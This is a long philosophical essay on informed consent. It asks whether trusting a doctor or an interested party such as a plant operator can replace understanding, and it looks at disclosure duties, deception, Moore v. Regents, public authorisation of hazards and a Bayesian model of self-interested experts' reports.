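Suppose the resident does find good reason to believe the operator, and signs the form on trust without reading past the first page. Has she released the operator from its duty not to endanger her? Bioethicists have argued for decades about patients who sign this way, so their debate is a good place to look for an answer.

Imagine two patients, Ines and Paul, with the same back trouble. Their surgeons recommend the same operation, which fuses two vertebrae with a metal implant. Each surgeon says that serious complications are rare and that other treatments exist, and offers to go through the details. Both patients decline, say they trust their surgeon, and sign the consent form. Ines's surgeon earns the same hospital salary whether or not he operates. Paul's surgeon owns the company that makes the implant. Page nine of the form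 mentions her ownership, but Paul doesn't read that far.

### What the standard view asks of patients

In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), Dougherty sorts the philosophical positions by the conditions they place on valid consent. A disclosure condition requires the party seeking consent to disclose certain information, while an understanding condition requires the person giving consent to understand certain information. Dougherty also distinguishes understanding a rudimentary description of an act from understanding its context, meaning its purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives. A patient might understand that "the surgeon will screw metal into my spine" without understanding the context.

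On the standard view, which Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp defended in their 1986 history of informed consent, a patient has to understand what she is consenting to. They argue that consent should be the patient's own autonomous act, and that nobody can autonomously authorise something without grasping what it involves. The understanding can come from any source. A patient who is a spinal surgeon may already have it, and her consent can be valid even if nobody tells her anything, though her doctors still have a duty to disclose.

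The main codes of research ethics are similarly demanding. The Declaration of Helsinki requires doctors to make sure that a volunteer has understood the information before they ask for consent. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, read such rules charitably, as asking for a rough idea of how likely and how bad the most common and most serious harms are. Ines and Paul don't meet even that standard, because they know only that harm is "rare". Paul's consent may also fail Faden and Beauchamp's requirement that a person understand whatever would have swayed their decision, because he might have refused if he had known who owned the company.

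The standard view faces a problem because many people don't understand as much as it requires. Millum and Bromwich cite a 2001 survey of American cancer patients in clinical trials, in which 29 per cent wrongly agreed that researchers had already proved the trial treatment to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40 per cent were unsure. Nearly two thirds did not identify that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. If the standard view is right, a good deal of medical research goes ahead without valid consent, yet there has been no outcry.

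Even experts who set the standard hesitate to apply it. Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt asked a panel to agree on what people must understand before they give samples to a biobank, a store of tissue for future research. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants still hadn't understood all of it after a review and a second test. For several of the facts, more than 30 per cent of the panel were unwilling to turn away someone who had failed to understand that fact. This is some evidence against the standard view, but it isn't very strong, because people often fall short of standards that are correct, and experts who value research have a reason to want it to continue.

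Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill hold an equally demanding view for a different reason. They think informed consent is mainly a way of granting permission rather than exercising autonomy. Granting permission requires successful communication, so the patient must understand whatever the doctor must disclose. Ines and Paul cut their conversations short, so their consent fails on this account too. But Manson and O'Neill also point out that a patient who understands a disclosure poorly may reasonably infer from it that the doctor has nothing to hide. That inference is sound in Ines's case. Paul could make it too, since his surgeon also offered to explain everything.

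### How little understanding might be enough

In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018), Millum and Bromwich argue that a person needs to understand only three things:

- that she is giving consent;
- how to give or refuse it; and
- what she is consenting to.

Valid consent also requires that the person giving it and the person receiving it share an understanding of which rights are being waived. If a doctor asks to "draw" a patient's blood and he thinks she means to sketch it, his yes doesn't permit her to use a needle. If they both understand that she will use a needle, he can permit it without knowing the risks, just as someone can lend a car without knowing why the borrower wants it.

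Millum and Bromwich's main example is Miguel, a man with advanced lung cancer who trusts his doctor too much. He joins an early trial of an experimental vaccine. His oncologist explains the most important points and gives him time to ask questions. After the first injection, she asks whether the risks worry him. He is surprised to hear that there are any, and says he is sure the vaccine is safe because she is a doctor. On Millum and Bromwich's account, he understood enough for valid consent because he knew he was letting her inject him with the vaccine.

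They support this with two further versions of the case. In one, the vaccine has a risk that no scientist has discovered. In the other, the oncologist knows about the risk but doesn't mention it. Miguel understands the same things in both, yet his consent seems valid only when nobody knew. Millum and Bromwich conclude that the oncologist's control over his decision invalidates his consent, not the gap in his understanding. The comparison shows that a patient can validly consent without understanding every relevant risk, but not that he can do so without understanding any, because in both versions Miguel has grasped some other risks and the warning that there may be more.

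Ines and Paul understand enough on this minimal view, though Paul's form is less satisfactory. Millum and Bromwich complain that long consent forms in legal language look like the terms and conditions people accept without reading, so a hospital can hardly expect patients to read them. If that is right, a sentence on page nine may not count as telling Paul anything. They also think a doctor can do wrong by acting on valid consent. In their example, a man called Billy stares out of the window while a doctor explains an experimental brain implant for epilepsy. He may know that surgeons will open his skull, but he has so much at stake that the surgeons should probably make sure he understands the dangers before operating.

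Dougherty thinks the dangers affect whether the consent itself is valid. In his main example, mortar fire has trapped a refugee in a shelter, and the medic who reaches her doesn't speak her language. If he moves her at once, she has a 50 per cent risk of paralysis. If he waits for engineers who could free her safely, there is a 10 per cent risk that the shelter will collapse and kill her. He could also prop up the structure, but that would crush her foot. He can convey only by gestures that he wants to move her, and she gives a thumbs-up. Although the medic has done everything he can to inform her, Dougherty judges her consent invalid because she doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the other options. The medic must do what is in her best interests, as he would if she were unconscious.

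A defender of trust could answer that her thumbs-up means "do what you think best", and that she is entitled to leave the decision to him. But if the medic were instead a contractor who made the same gestures and would earn a bonus for clearing the site by noon, her thumbs-up would look much less like permission, although she would understand no less. Perhaps her thumbs-up counted as permission in the medic's case because her trust was well placed. Dougherty's explanation is that her interests were guiding the medic all along and her gesture never justified moving her. The example fits both explanations, and on either one the contractor can't rely on her thumbs-up.

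Dougherty doesn't require patients to know much detail. A patient who can't follow an explanation of the side effects may still know that there is a large chance of minor ones, and this may be enough for her to take responsibility for not knowing what they are. Ines and Paul know that serious complications are rare and that other treatments exist, so they may both meet his standard. But they have only their surgeons' word for this. If Guerrero is right that an interested expert's word doesn't by itself give the listener knowledge, Paul has only a true belief. Dougherty writes that people need to know the possible consequences of what they agree to, which suggests that Paul's consent is in doubt. But elsewhere he treats understanding as the ability to conceive of a possibility, and Paul can do that no matter who told him about it.

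In *When understanding fails*, published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Pinto discusses vaccine trials during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some were designed to give volunteers increasing doses until they fell ill, and volunteers who received a placebo had to go without a genuine vaccine. Pinto argues that volunteers who didn't understand these things did not validly consent, even if they had a good opportunity to learn them. In his view, valid consent requires people to understand when a transaction has features that violate the norms of the medical practice they know.

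Pinto's condition could distinguish Ines's consent from Paul's. Nothing about Ines's operation departs from what patients expect. Paul may expect surgeons to earn a fee, but probably not that his surgeon profits from the implant she recommends. If her ownership breaks the norms he is used to, his consent is invalid because he didn't know about it, even though he knows as much about spinal surgery as Ines does. The condition also helps explain what goes wrong when people like Miguel consent on trust. They learned to trust doctors who were treating them, and they extend that trust to a transaction with a different purpose. The condition protects the resident less, because she has never dealt with a plant before and has few expectations for the operator to break.

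### The case for consent based on trust

All these philosophers ask how much a patient must understand. In *Is consent based on trust morally inferior to consent based on information?* (2017), Kongsholm and Kappel ask instead whether patients lose anything of moral importance when they consent because they trust the person asking, without weighing the information. Their answer, in words that BioEdge's *Trust me, I’m a doctor* quotes, is that "under appropriate conditions" they don't. The argument goes roughly like this:

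1. Valid consent serves four moral concerns, which are autonomy, voluntariness, non-manipulation and non-exploitation.
2. Consent based on trust is inferior only if it serves these concerns less well than consent based on information.
3. In everyday life people often act on their trust in whoever proposes something, even when their well-being is at stake, and in the right circumstances nobody thinks them imprudent or irresponsible.
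4. Situations that share the same relevant features deserve the same verdict, and a decision to take part in medical research shares the features of these everyday decisions.
5. So a decision to take part on trust can be as prudent and as autonomous as one based on information.
6. Trust also has the potential to serve the other three concerns at least as well.

Kongsholm and Kappel conclude that consent based on trust is not inferior. Their argument is persuasive for Ines. For Paul, whose surgeon gains if he agrees, the first problem is the comparison with everyday life. Letting a friend choose the restaurant isn't imprudent, but most people would think it imprudent to buy a house because the seller says the roof is sound, and Paul resembles the house buyer in at least one relevant way. Kongsholm and Kappel could reply that Paul's circumstances are not the right ones for consent based on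 trust. That would save the argument, but it would no longer cover cases where the party asking for consent has a stake in the answer.

Voluntariness survives better. Nobody has threatened Paul or pressed him, and he is as free to walk away as Ines is.

Manipulation is harder to assess, because a source with a stake chooses what the patient hears whether or not he wants information. If Paul had asked for the details, his surgeon could have dwelt on the patients whom exercise failed to help and hurried over those whose implants came loose. Doctors without such a stake also manipulate information. *An Exploratory Study on Information Manipulation by Doctors*, a survey of doctors across Japan, found that more than 60 per cent said that manipulating information was necessary when explaining a treatment for consent, that they had done it, and that it was ethically acceptable. The researchers suspect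 that they often did it for the patient's good. Kongsholm and Kappel only compare trust with information, and their comparison looks fair if doctors manipulate the information too. But information gives other people something to check, which trust alone does not. Paul could show a list of complication rates to another surgeon, and a court could compare it with the hospital's records.

*When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* offers a test for influences that a patient can't see. A medical professional may use them only if revealing them wouldn't give the patient a justified reason for resentment, and only if she isn't abusing her superior power. Ines would presumably have no complaint if she learned all the ways her surgeon had influenced her. Paul could reasonably resent a surgeon who had encouraged his trust while she stood to profit from it, even if the implant was the right one for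 him.

Trust seems clearly worse than understanding at protecting Paul from exploitation. To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, and his surgeon could take advantage of his trust. Selling an overpriced or second-rate implant would be difficult if patients compared implants, but it is easy when they rely on trust. Kongsholm and Kappel can answer this objection, because they accept trust only where the person or institution has proved trustworthy. An owner who always recommends a rival's implant when it is better may fully deserve Paul's trust. But Paul has never checked whether his surgeon does this, and he has less reason than Ines to assume it.

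Segerdahl (2017) accepts that consent based on trust need not be inferior, but objects to treating it as a separate kind. He sees information and trust as two dimensions of the same consent. When researchers take the trouble to explain a study, they show that they are responsible and respectful, which can lead a volunteer to say that she trusts them and doesn't need to hear more. According to an abstract for the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law conference (2025), people judge how much effort a decision deserves partly by how trustworthy the people involved and the setting appear, and being offered information also helps persuade them that their trust is justified, even if they don't take it all in.

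This seems true of many patients, but it helps Ines more than it helps Paul, because a self-interested surgeon can offer explanations too. *Proxies of Trustworthiness* lists informed consent, anonymised data, public engagement, openness and accountability among the signs by which health researchers try to show that they deserve trust. But Ines and Paul received the same offer of an explanation, so neither can tell from it which kind of surgeon they have.

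*All you Need is Trust?*, a study of how people in the Colombo district of Sri Lanka think about consenting to genomic research, suggests "informed trust" as a basis for consent where scientific literacy is low. This might meet the difficulty. The researchers say that they have no conclusive argument for it, and that scientists would have to earn trust rather than simply exploit people's existing habits of trusting. Under this proposal, Paul wouldn't need to understand spinal fusion, but he would need to understand some things about his surgeon, including what she owns.

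### Whether trusting is like delegating

Martin (2023), in *Trustworthiness as information*, argues that a person's trustworthiness is itself information that can satisfy the understanding condition, whereas Kongsholm and Kappel treat trust and information as separate. Dougherty distinguishes information about the nature of an act from information about its context, and Martin argues that either kind alone can be enough for consent to change someone's duties. He then compares consent with delegation, which also changes what somebody else is morally permitted to do. People who delegate often rely on trust without knowing exactly what the other person will do or what the risks are. Martin concludes that trustworthiness can take the place of this knowledge in consent too.

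One of Dougherty's examples supports Martin. Taylor asks Cameron for permission to do something to him as a surprise, and Cameron agrees. He seems to have consented, though he hardly knows to what. Dougherty replies that Cameron probably has a range of possible surprises in mind. If the surprise turned out to be a punch, he could complain that he never agreed to that. So Cameron is relying on some understanding as well as on Taylor's good will. Still, Dougherty finds the question finely balanced and only tentatively endorses the claim that people must understand the basic nature of what they consent to.

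The comparison with delegation is weaker when the other party has a stake. Suppose a woman lets her lawyer sell her house. She doesn't know who will buy it or for how much, but the lawyer takes on a duty to get her a good deal. She wouldn't give the same authority to the buyer, however pleasant he seemed. Delegation normally gives the other person a new duty to act on one's behalf, whereas consent releases them from a duty. Someone who consents on trust therefore gives up a protection and doesn't automatically get another in return.

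Martin could point out that surgeons already have a duty to serve their patients, whether or not they own the device. That makes Ines's surgeon much like the lawyer. Paul's surgeon resembles a lawyer who also wants to buy the house, because she owes him her best judgement but profits if she reaches one particular conclusion. The operator has no general duty to serve the resident, so the comparison with the lawyer gives the resident very little reason to sign on trust.

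*Reconsidering Inducing Immunity?*, a reply to critics in a debate on vaccination, argues that trustworthiness is always specific to a domain and requires some shared interests or values, so that the trusting person can safely assume the other is committed to the same thing. Paul and his surgeon both want the operation to go well, but their interests may differ on whether it should happen.

If trustworthiness is information, a patient can be misinformed about it. A patient who wrongly believes that exercise can't help him has failed to understand his alternatives, and one who wrongly believes that his surgeon is impartial has likewise failed to understand what his consent depends on. So Martin's argument doesn't support the view that a trusting patient needn't know about his surgeon's finances. Paul could perhaps consent without knowing the complication rates, but he would then have a greater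 need to know about page nine.

### Whether consent rules exist to protect trust

Some bioethicists connect trust and consent in the opposite direction, defending consent rules as a way to preserve trust. *Using informed consent to save trust* (Eyal, 2012) examines a simple version of this argument. People will seek medical advice, follow it and volunteer for research only if they trust doctors, so it is usually wrong to endanger that trust. Because coercion, deception and other violations of consent seriously endanger it, the rules against them are justified.

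Eyal thinks the argument can't explain what most people believe about consent. He imagines a nurse who secretly adds a drug to a sleeping patient's drip after the patient has refused it. The drug will probably help the patient, and nobody outside the medical team will find out, so public trust is in no danger. Yet most people would say that the nurse has wronged the patient. Someone might object that such secrets occasionally get out, and that people would then suspect doctors everywhere of doing the same. Eyal replies that the chance of discovery is sometimes too small for this to matter. If secrecy were always too risky, he argues, a perfectly rational cheat who needed people's trust would never cheat.

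Paul's surgeon could use the same gap. Her ownership wouldn't damage patients' trust if they never learned of it, but telling them might. Eyal imagines a doctor who tells a patient that she will probably "earn a fortune" if he has the operation, but that she wouldn't recommend it unless it looked promising for him. He doubts that such honesty would simply reassure people. They may wonder what else she is hiding, and remember the money long after they have forgotten that she told them. Someone who cared only about keeping patients' trust would sometimes have a reason to withhold this information.

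Defenders of consent rules can say that the aim is to make doctors trustworthy, not merely trusted. Eyal points out that patients might not need to understand much for this to work. If they could easily get a full account of the facts, and felt free to demand one, fear of exposure and punishment might keep doctors honest. Ines and Paul could then benefit from the information being available, even if neither read it. But patients who trust their doctors have little reason to demand an account, so Paul would be safer if somebody else inspected his surgeon's dealings without waiting for him to ask.

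Eyal's most basic objection to the view that consent rules exist to preserve trust is that the need for trust already presupposes some requirement of consent. Doctors depend on their patients' trust because they are not allowed to treat people by force, and they would need it much less if they were. This objection leaves open whether an individual patient can consent by trusting.

### Trusting someone to choose, to inform and not to harm

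*'You have to put a lot of trust in me'*, a study of mental health apps, explains that O'Neill thinks we should judge people's honesty, competence and reliability for particular tasks. A doctor may be trustworthy about injections but not about car repairs. When Paul says "I trust you" to his surgeon, he is trusting her to choose for him, to inform him and not to harm him, and her stake affects each of these differently.

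When he lets her choose, he relies on her to weigh the options by what matters to him, such as how much pain he can put up with and how long he can stay off work. Her ownership is a strong reason not to rely on her for this, because she earns money from only one of the options. Ines can more reasonably let her salaried surgeon choose, but he may still judge badly because he likes operating or knows too little about how she lives.

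When Paul relies on his surgeon for information, he needs her to be honest about the facts, but he can still make the decision himself. Her stake gives her a motive to mislead him here too, but he can check what she tells him against other sources, which he can't do with how she privately weighs his interests.

Trusting the surgeon not to harm him is more reasonable than either. The patient relies on her skill, and on her doing only what he agreed to. Her stake may even help, since a botched operation would be bad for her company. The philosopher Eli Benjamin Israel (2024) argues that consent is valid only if the person giving it has justified trust that the other party will stay within the scope of that consent. Israel follows Hawley's account of trust as reliance on a commitment, and describes this trust as a belief that the other party is able and willing to act as expected. But such trust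 can't replace all understanding, since a patient who has no idea what he agreed to can't expect his surgeon to keep within it.

Paul could therefore ask a surgeon with no stake in the implant whether he should have the operation, and still let the owner perform it. He would know little more about spinal fusion than before, but his trust would be about as well placed as Ines's. If he also lets the owner decide whether he should have the operation, his consent is worse than Ines's unless the owner's stake doesn't affect her judgement, and he has no evidence that it doesn't.

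Dougherty intends his central claims to apply outside medicine, as Millum and Bromwich do their minimal view, so the resident can divide her trust in the same way. She may have good reason to expect the operator to avoid an explosion at its own plant, and to keep within any limits that she and her neighbours agree with it. But if she signs without understanding the danger, she also lets the operator decide how much danger she should live with. To decide that for herself, she needs at least a rough idea of how likely a leak is and what it would do to her, which she can currently get only from the operator.

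## What the party that needs consent must disclose

Paul's consent looked doubtful partly because his surgeon mentioned her ownership of the implant company only on page nine of a form. Some philosophers think that conduct like hers matters more than Paul's state of mind. In their view, consent can fail because of how the party asking for it behaved, even if the person giving it understood enough.

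### Scanlon's hazardous waste case

In *The Significance of Choice*, Scanlon (1986) imagines town officials who have to move hazardous waste from an illegal dump near some houses. The waste will seep into the water supply if they leave it there, but if they dig it up, some chemicals will escape and could damage the lungs of unusually sensitive people nearby. The officials fence off the site, wet the waste down, use covered trucks, and warn everyone to stay indoors. Some people are hurt anyway. One man never heard the warnings, despite the mailings, radio announcements and sound trucks, and went for his usual walk. A woman heard them but was curious, so she sneaked past the guards and climbed the fence.

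Scanlon thinks the woman has no complaint because the officials gave her a good opportunity to avoid the danger. He rejects what he calls the Forfeiture View, which says that she gave up her right to complain by consciously choosing to face the danger. On that view, her case differs from that of the man, who has no complaint only because the officials did all they reasonably could. Scanlon supports his position with the example of another resident, who heard the warning, forgot it, and was exercising in his yard when the trucks went by. This resident never decided to take a risk, yet he seems no more entitled to complain than the woman.

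If Scanlon is right, a voluntary choice doesn't by itself show that the people who offered it did enough. We know we sometimes choose badly, so we reasonably want some protection against our own mistakes. Officials who put up warning signs at a dangerous site but no fence might have done too little, even for someone who read the signs and walked in.

### Dougherty's Facilitative Duty Principle

Dougherty applies Scanlon's idea to consent. He says the party asking for consent has "facilitative duties" to put the other person in a good enough position to decide. Under his Facilitative Duty Principle, if a party breaches such a duty and the breach explains the other person's choice, the party can't use that choice to justify interfering with the person's body, property or anything else under their authority. For example, if a doctor doesn't tell a patient that removing his prostate will make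 him sterile, and the patient signs the form but would have refused had he known, the doctor can't use the signature to justify the operation. The principle also covers a doctor whose sedative makes a patient careless about risks, and an officer who threatens a prisoner with undeserved punishment unless the prisoner joins a study.

Under this principle, the breach invalidates the patient's consent only if it explains his choice. If sterility made no difference to his decision, the principle gives no reason to doubt his consent. He can still complain that the doctor was negligent, because she took the risk that the information would matter to him. But Dougherty treats that as a different wrong from operating on someone against his expressed will.

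This distinction seems right, but it does little to help the party that kept quiet. Suppose the plant operator hides a failed inspection from 100 neighbours. All of them sign, and 70 would have signed even if they had known about it. If nothing else is wrong, the operator has 70 valid consents and 30 invalid ones, but it can't know which are which without telling everyone about the inspection and asking again.

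### How a deceiver controls a decision

Bromwich and Millum, who think valid consent requires very little understanding, explain the effect of deception differently in *Lies, Control, and Consent* (2018). They were replying to Dougherty's earlier view that people consent only to what they would still accept if they knew all its features. Dougherty himself had raised a difficult case for that view. Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement, and neither of them knows that they once belonged to Stalin. Courtney would have refused if she had known. The earlier view implies that her consent is invalid, though Candace has an excuse. Bromwich and Millum think it is valid, because Candace knew no more than Courtney did and so had no control over Courtney's decision.

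One account of consent compares deception with coercion. Suppose Yadira wants fifty dollars from Dashawn. She could threaten to post intimate pictures of him online, or she could tell him she is collecting for child refugees, knowing he worries about them, and keep the money. Either way, she influences his decision to serve her own purposes in a way she has no right to. On this account, deception invalidates consent when the deceiver conceals a fact that would have changed the other person's decision and has reason to think it would.

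This explains how a missing fact can invalidate consent even if the person didn't need to understand it, as in the version of Miguel's case where his oncologist kept quiet about a risk she knew of. Bromwich and Millum (2013), in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, had already argued that the problem in such cases can't be a lack of understanding. If valid consent required people to understand every relevant fact, nobody could consent to medical research, because the researchers don't know all the facts either. If it required people to understand only the relevant facts that the researcher knows, it would be hard to see why her knowledge should affect whether they know what they are agreeing to. Bromwich and Millum argue that her knowledge matters because it gives her power over the participants' decision.

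In *Deception and Consent*, Dougherty calls an account "duty-first" if it begins with the duties of the party asking for consent. His Facilitative Duty Principle and Bromwich and Millum's account are both duty-first. He points out that such accounts must specify which duties matter, because some deception is compatible with valid consent. Someone leasing out her car may mislead a customer about the lowest price she would accept, but not about the car's critical features. Similarly, the operator might be free to hide how much it would pay for its neighbours' agreement, but not the state of its valves.

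### Five failures, from worst to mildest

Suppose a relief valve at the plant is faulty. The operator could fail the resident in at least five ways:

- it lies, telling her that the valve passed an inspection it failed;
- it says nothing about the failed inspection;
- it describes the inspection accurately but doesn't mention that it will sell the plant as soon as the neighbours sign;
- its engineers sincerely conclude that the fault is harmless, because their jobs depend on the expansion and this has coloured their judgement; or
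- the valve has a flaw that no existing test could have found.

**Lying.** The lie invalidates her consent on both accounts if she would have refused had she known the truth. Neil Manson thinks some lies are too weak to do this. If knowing about the failed inspection would only just have tipped her against signing, he thinks her decision may still be voluntary enough for valid consent. Bromwich and Millum reply that the lie controlled the decision she actually made, and that it doesn't matter what she would have done if she had cared slightly less about the inspection. Their reply is convincing, because people who are close to refusing are the ones a liar most needs to deceive.

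Leaving out a known risk can deceive someone, just as a lie can. A doctor who lists a drug's side effects but omits a serious one implies that the list is complete. In their 2013 paper, Bromwich and Millum say that a researcher's silence deceives if she knows a fact, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and doesn't disclose it, even if she means no harm. In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients. They withheld the fact that the cells were cancerous to avoid frightening the patients. Bromwich and Millum point out that this worry was evidence that the patients would have cared.

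They also treat information as undisclosed if the listener predictably won't understand it. A doctor who learns that patients often mistake research for treatment has to change how she explains her studies. By the same reasoning, if the operator knows its neighbours take "within permitted limits" to mean "harmless", it has to correct them.

Dougherty thinks "control" is the wrong word for some of these failures. A researcher who doesn't hand out information sheets because he thinks nobody reads them is no more controlling volunteers than a lazy professor is controlling students when his sloppy course description leads them to choose the wrong course. Consent fails in that example on both accounts, though for different reasons. In other cases the accounts differ on whether consent fails at all. Suppose a researcher doesn't know about a risk that is well documented in the medical literature.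 Bromwich and Millum think that her incompetence wrongs the volunteer but that his consent may be valid, since she gained no control over him. Dougherty's disclosure condition covers whatever the party asking can reasonably be expected to know, which presumably includes a well-known risk. So he would apparently say that the volunteer's consent is invalid if the risk would have changed his mind.

Dougherty's verdict fits the operator's case better, because otherwise the operator would benefit from not reading its own inspection reports. Bromwich and Millum can partly answer this worry, because they say a researcher exercises illegitimate control if she chooses not to learn a fact she suspects is relevant. But that doesn't cover an operator that simply never got round to reading the reports.

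Dougherty thinks that whether hiding a stake invalidates consent depends on why there is a duty to disclose it. He imagines an election candidate who illegally conceals a donation and is then invited to dinner by a neighbour who would not have asked him if she had known. The candidate has acted wrongly, but he isn't trespassing in her house, because the duty to declare donations exists to inform the public about politicians, not to help people choose their dinner guests. But a volunteer who wants nothing to do with tobacco companies might not validly consent to a study if the researcher hides that a tobacco company is paying for it.

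People who rely on an expert's word need to know about the expert's stake to judge how far to believe everything else she tells them. The resident might discount the operator's promises about the next twenty years if she knew the operator was about to sell. Dougherty mentions conflicts of interest among the things researchers must declare for public transparency, which might suggest that hiding one leaves consent intact. But the duty to disclose a stake seems to rest partly on the resident's interest in deciding well, and a breach that changes her decision would invalidate her consent. Bromwich and Millum would agree, provided the operator had reason to think the sale would matter to her.

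Bromwich and Millum allow some secrets. If a volunteer who refuses to help adulterers asks a researcher whether her colleague has been faithful to his wife, she shouldn't tell him, but she must make it clear that she is withholding something. The operator might likewise say that its plans for the business are confidential. But Bromwich and Millum also think that a researcher may not sign a contract that stops her from disclosing a drug's risks, even if she tells volunteers about the contract. Similarly, an operator that agreed to keep the sale secret may have created its own excuse for not disclosing it.

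Paul's surgeon disclosed her stake, though not where he was likely to see it. Dougherty thinks people can take responsibility for not knowing what they chose not to learn from a proper disclosure, and Bromwich and Millum require only a fair opportunity to understand. But when Paul declined to hear about the operation, he had no reason to suspect that he was also declining to hear about his surgeon's finances.

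Neither account directly addresses experts whose judgement is sincere but biased, but the two seem to give different answers. The engineers aren't concealing anything they know, so on Bromwich and Millum's account the resident's consent stands. Dougherty requires reasonable steps, so if an outside engineer could easily have found the mistake, and the operator should have asked one, the operator has arguably breached a duty to her. On either account, the operator can tell her that the engineers' jobs depend on the expansion, even if the engineers can't see how this affects them.

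Dougherty imagines a researcher who gives a patient a radium enema in 1900, before anyone knew that radioactivity was dangerous, and discloses every risk he knows about. The researcher has breached no duty to inform and has no hidden knowledge with which to control the patient, so neither account gives the patient grounds to say that his consent was invalid. Dougherty also has a separate understanding condition, but he bases it on a principle about parties who know that the other person is badly placed to choose. Unlike the medic in Dougherty's refugee example, the researcher did not know this. Still, experts often know that their knowledge has gaps. In Bromwich and Millum's examples, the researcher tells volunteers that there may be unknown risks. An operator that has barely tested a new process and says only that it has "no known risks" is leaving out how little testing it has done.

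### Moore v. Regents

In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California required doctors to disclose their own stake in a patient's treatment. John Moore went to the UCLA Medical Center in 1976 with hairy-cell leukaemia. According to his complaint, his physician, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen and arranged before the operation to use parts of it for research, without telling Moore. Over the next seven years Moore travelled repeatedly from Seattle to give blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm, because Golde had said the visits were necessary for his health. Golde developed a cell line from Moore's cells, which the university patented. A company gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000 over three years. When Moore asked whether his cells had any commercial value, he was told they had none.

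Golde argued that research on cells already outside a patient's body can't affect the patient's medical interests. The court agreed, but only for doctors who have no research plans when they recommend the procedure. A doctor who already has such plans might take them into account "consciously or unconsciously", and a reasonable patient would want to know that. The court held that, to obtain informed consent, a doctor must disclose any personal interest unrelated to the patient's health, whether in research or money, that may affect his medical judgement. This duty applied even though removing the spleen had improved Moore's condition. Because the duty covers any such interest that may affect a doctor's judgement, nobody has to prove that a particular doctor was biased.

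The court asked whether a reasonable patient would want the information, not whether Moore himself would have refused. Dougherty's principle might treat the operation and the later visits differently. Moore might well have agreed to the operation anyway, since he had been told his life was in danger, but he would have had much less reason to keep flying to Los Angeles if he had known that the visits served Golde's research.

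The court was deciding only whether Moore could sue, so it assumed that his allegations were true. It placed the duty to disclose on Golde, as Moore's physician, and not on the university, the other researcher or the companies. It rejected Moore's claim that using his cells amounted to taking his property. It accepted that some research interests affect a doctor's recommendation too little to need disclosing, and that hearing about a doctor's interests might distract patients from their health. Whether such disclosures help patients is an empirical question. The ruling is of little use to the resident, because the operator isn't her doctor.

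### When a whole public has to decide

A patient who refuses an operation stops only his own, but a leak from the plant would drift over the whole town. If 900 of 1,000 residents sign the form, the other 100 will breathe the same air, and their neighbours can't waive the operator's duty to them. Yet if every resident had a veto, the town could hardly do anything hazardous, even move waste away from its own water supply.

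The operator also doesn't know most of these people personally. Bromwich and Millum expect a researcher to disclose what volunteers usually care about, plus anything she has reason to think matters to this particular volunteer. A leaflet can cover the usual concerns, but an operator that relies on one won't find out that a reader has misunderstood it or has a child with asthma. Unlike Paul, residents can't easily get a second opinion. If only the operator's engineers know the plant, everyone hears the same account and nobody else can correct it.

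One reply is that members of the public don't each have to consent, because an elected council or a referendum can authorise the plant on everyone's behalf. Scanlon's officials don't ask each resident for permission to dig, and they seem to act rightly. In a later passage, quoted in a forum discussion called *Risks and impositions*, Scanlon considers a principle that would allow risky projects if enough care is taken. People who are injured would have a reason to reject it, but people who benefit from such projects would have a reason to reject a stricter one. On this view, the risk has to be justifiable to everyone, but not everyone has to have agreed to it.

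Residents may still demand a say. Kristin Shrader-Frechette's *Risk and Rationality* mentions people in New Jersey who took public officials hostage after being excluded from decisions about a hazardous waste facility in their neighbourhood.

Even if political authorisation can replace individual consent, the operator still seems to need to be similarly honest, because a council that has to take the operator's word is in much the same position as the resident. A natural extension of Dougherty's principle is that the operator can't appeal to the vote if its breach of a duty to inform explains why the council voted yes. The candidate in Dougherty's example could keep his dinner invitation because his duty of disclosure had nothing to do with dinner. The operator has no such defence, because its duty to be open with the council exists to help the council make this decision.

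In a referendum, a lie could change many people's votes without changing the result. Suppose the town approves the plant by 60 per cent to 40. If the operator's lie moved 5 per cent of voters from no to yes, the plant would have won 55 to 45 without it. If the lie moved 15 per cent, the plant would have lost without it. The lie wrongs the voters it deceived in both cases, but it explains the authorisation only in the second.

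The operator can't justify the danger by citing a permit it got by lying. Someone could object that political decisions have to stay binding despite some deception, since otherwise nobody would know which laws to obey. That may be a good reason for residents not to blockade the plant while the council reconsiders, but it doesn't justify the operator in exposing them to the danger.

But a council can order inspections and hire its own engineers, so it may not need to trust the operator as much as the resident does. If there are no independent engineers to hire, the council's approval depends on the operator's word, just as the resident's signature does. If the operator wins a vote by lying, it also endangers the people who didn't believe the lie and voted no.

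## Mathematical models of reports from interested experts

A council or resident with only the operator's word to go on can use Bayes' rule to work out how much it should change their minds. They need to know how likely danger seemed beforehand, and how often operators of safe plants and operators of dangerous plants would each say what this operator said.

### Reassurances and warnings in numbers

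In a simple model, 1,000 towns each have a plant, and 100 of the plants are dangerous. Each operator knows whether its plant is dangerous and tells its neighbours either "safe" or "dangerous". Operators of safe plants say "safe" 99 per cent of the time, so 891 of the 900 do. If operators of dangerous plants are candid and say "safe" only 5 per cent of the time, five of them do. A resident who hears "safe" then lives in one of 896 towns, five of which have a dangerous plant, so the chance of danger has fallen from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. But if operators of dangerous plants say "safe" 90 per cent of the time, she lives in one of 981 towns, 90 of which have a dangerous plant, and the chance of danger is still about 9 per cent.

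The value of a warning also depends on how candid operators are. Nine operators of safe plants say "dangerous" by mistake. If operators of dangerous plants are candid, 95 of them also say it, and a warning raises the chance of danger to 91 per cent. If they usually reassure, only ten of them give a warning, and a warning raises the chance to just 53 per cent. This is low for a statement against interest because of the nine false alarms. If operators never raised false alarms because they had so much to lose, any warning from them would be conclusive.

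Suppose the resident hears instead from a company that sells gas alarms, which gains if she is frightened. The company calls 99 per cent of dangerous plants dangerous, but also 80 per cent of safe ones. Its warning is therefore only weak evidence of danger, but if it tells her she doesn't need an alarm, she can be as confident as if a candid operator had reassured her.

| Speaker | Chance of danger after "safe" | Chance of danger after "dangerous" |
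|---|---|---|
| Candid operator | 0.6% | 91% |
| Operator that usually reassures | 9% | 53% |
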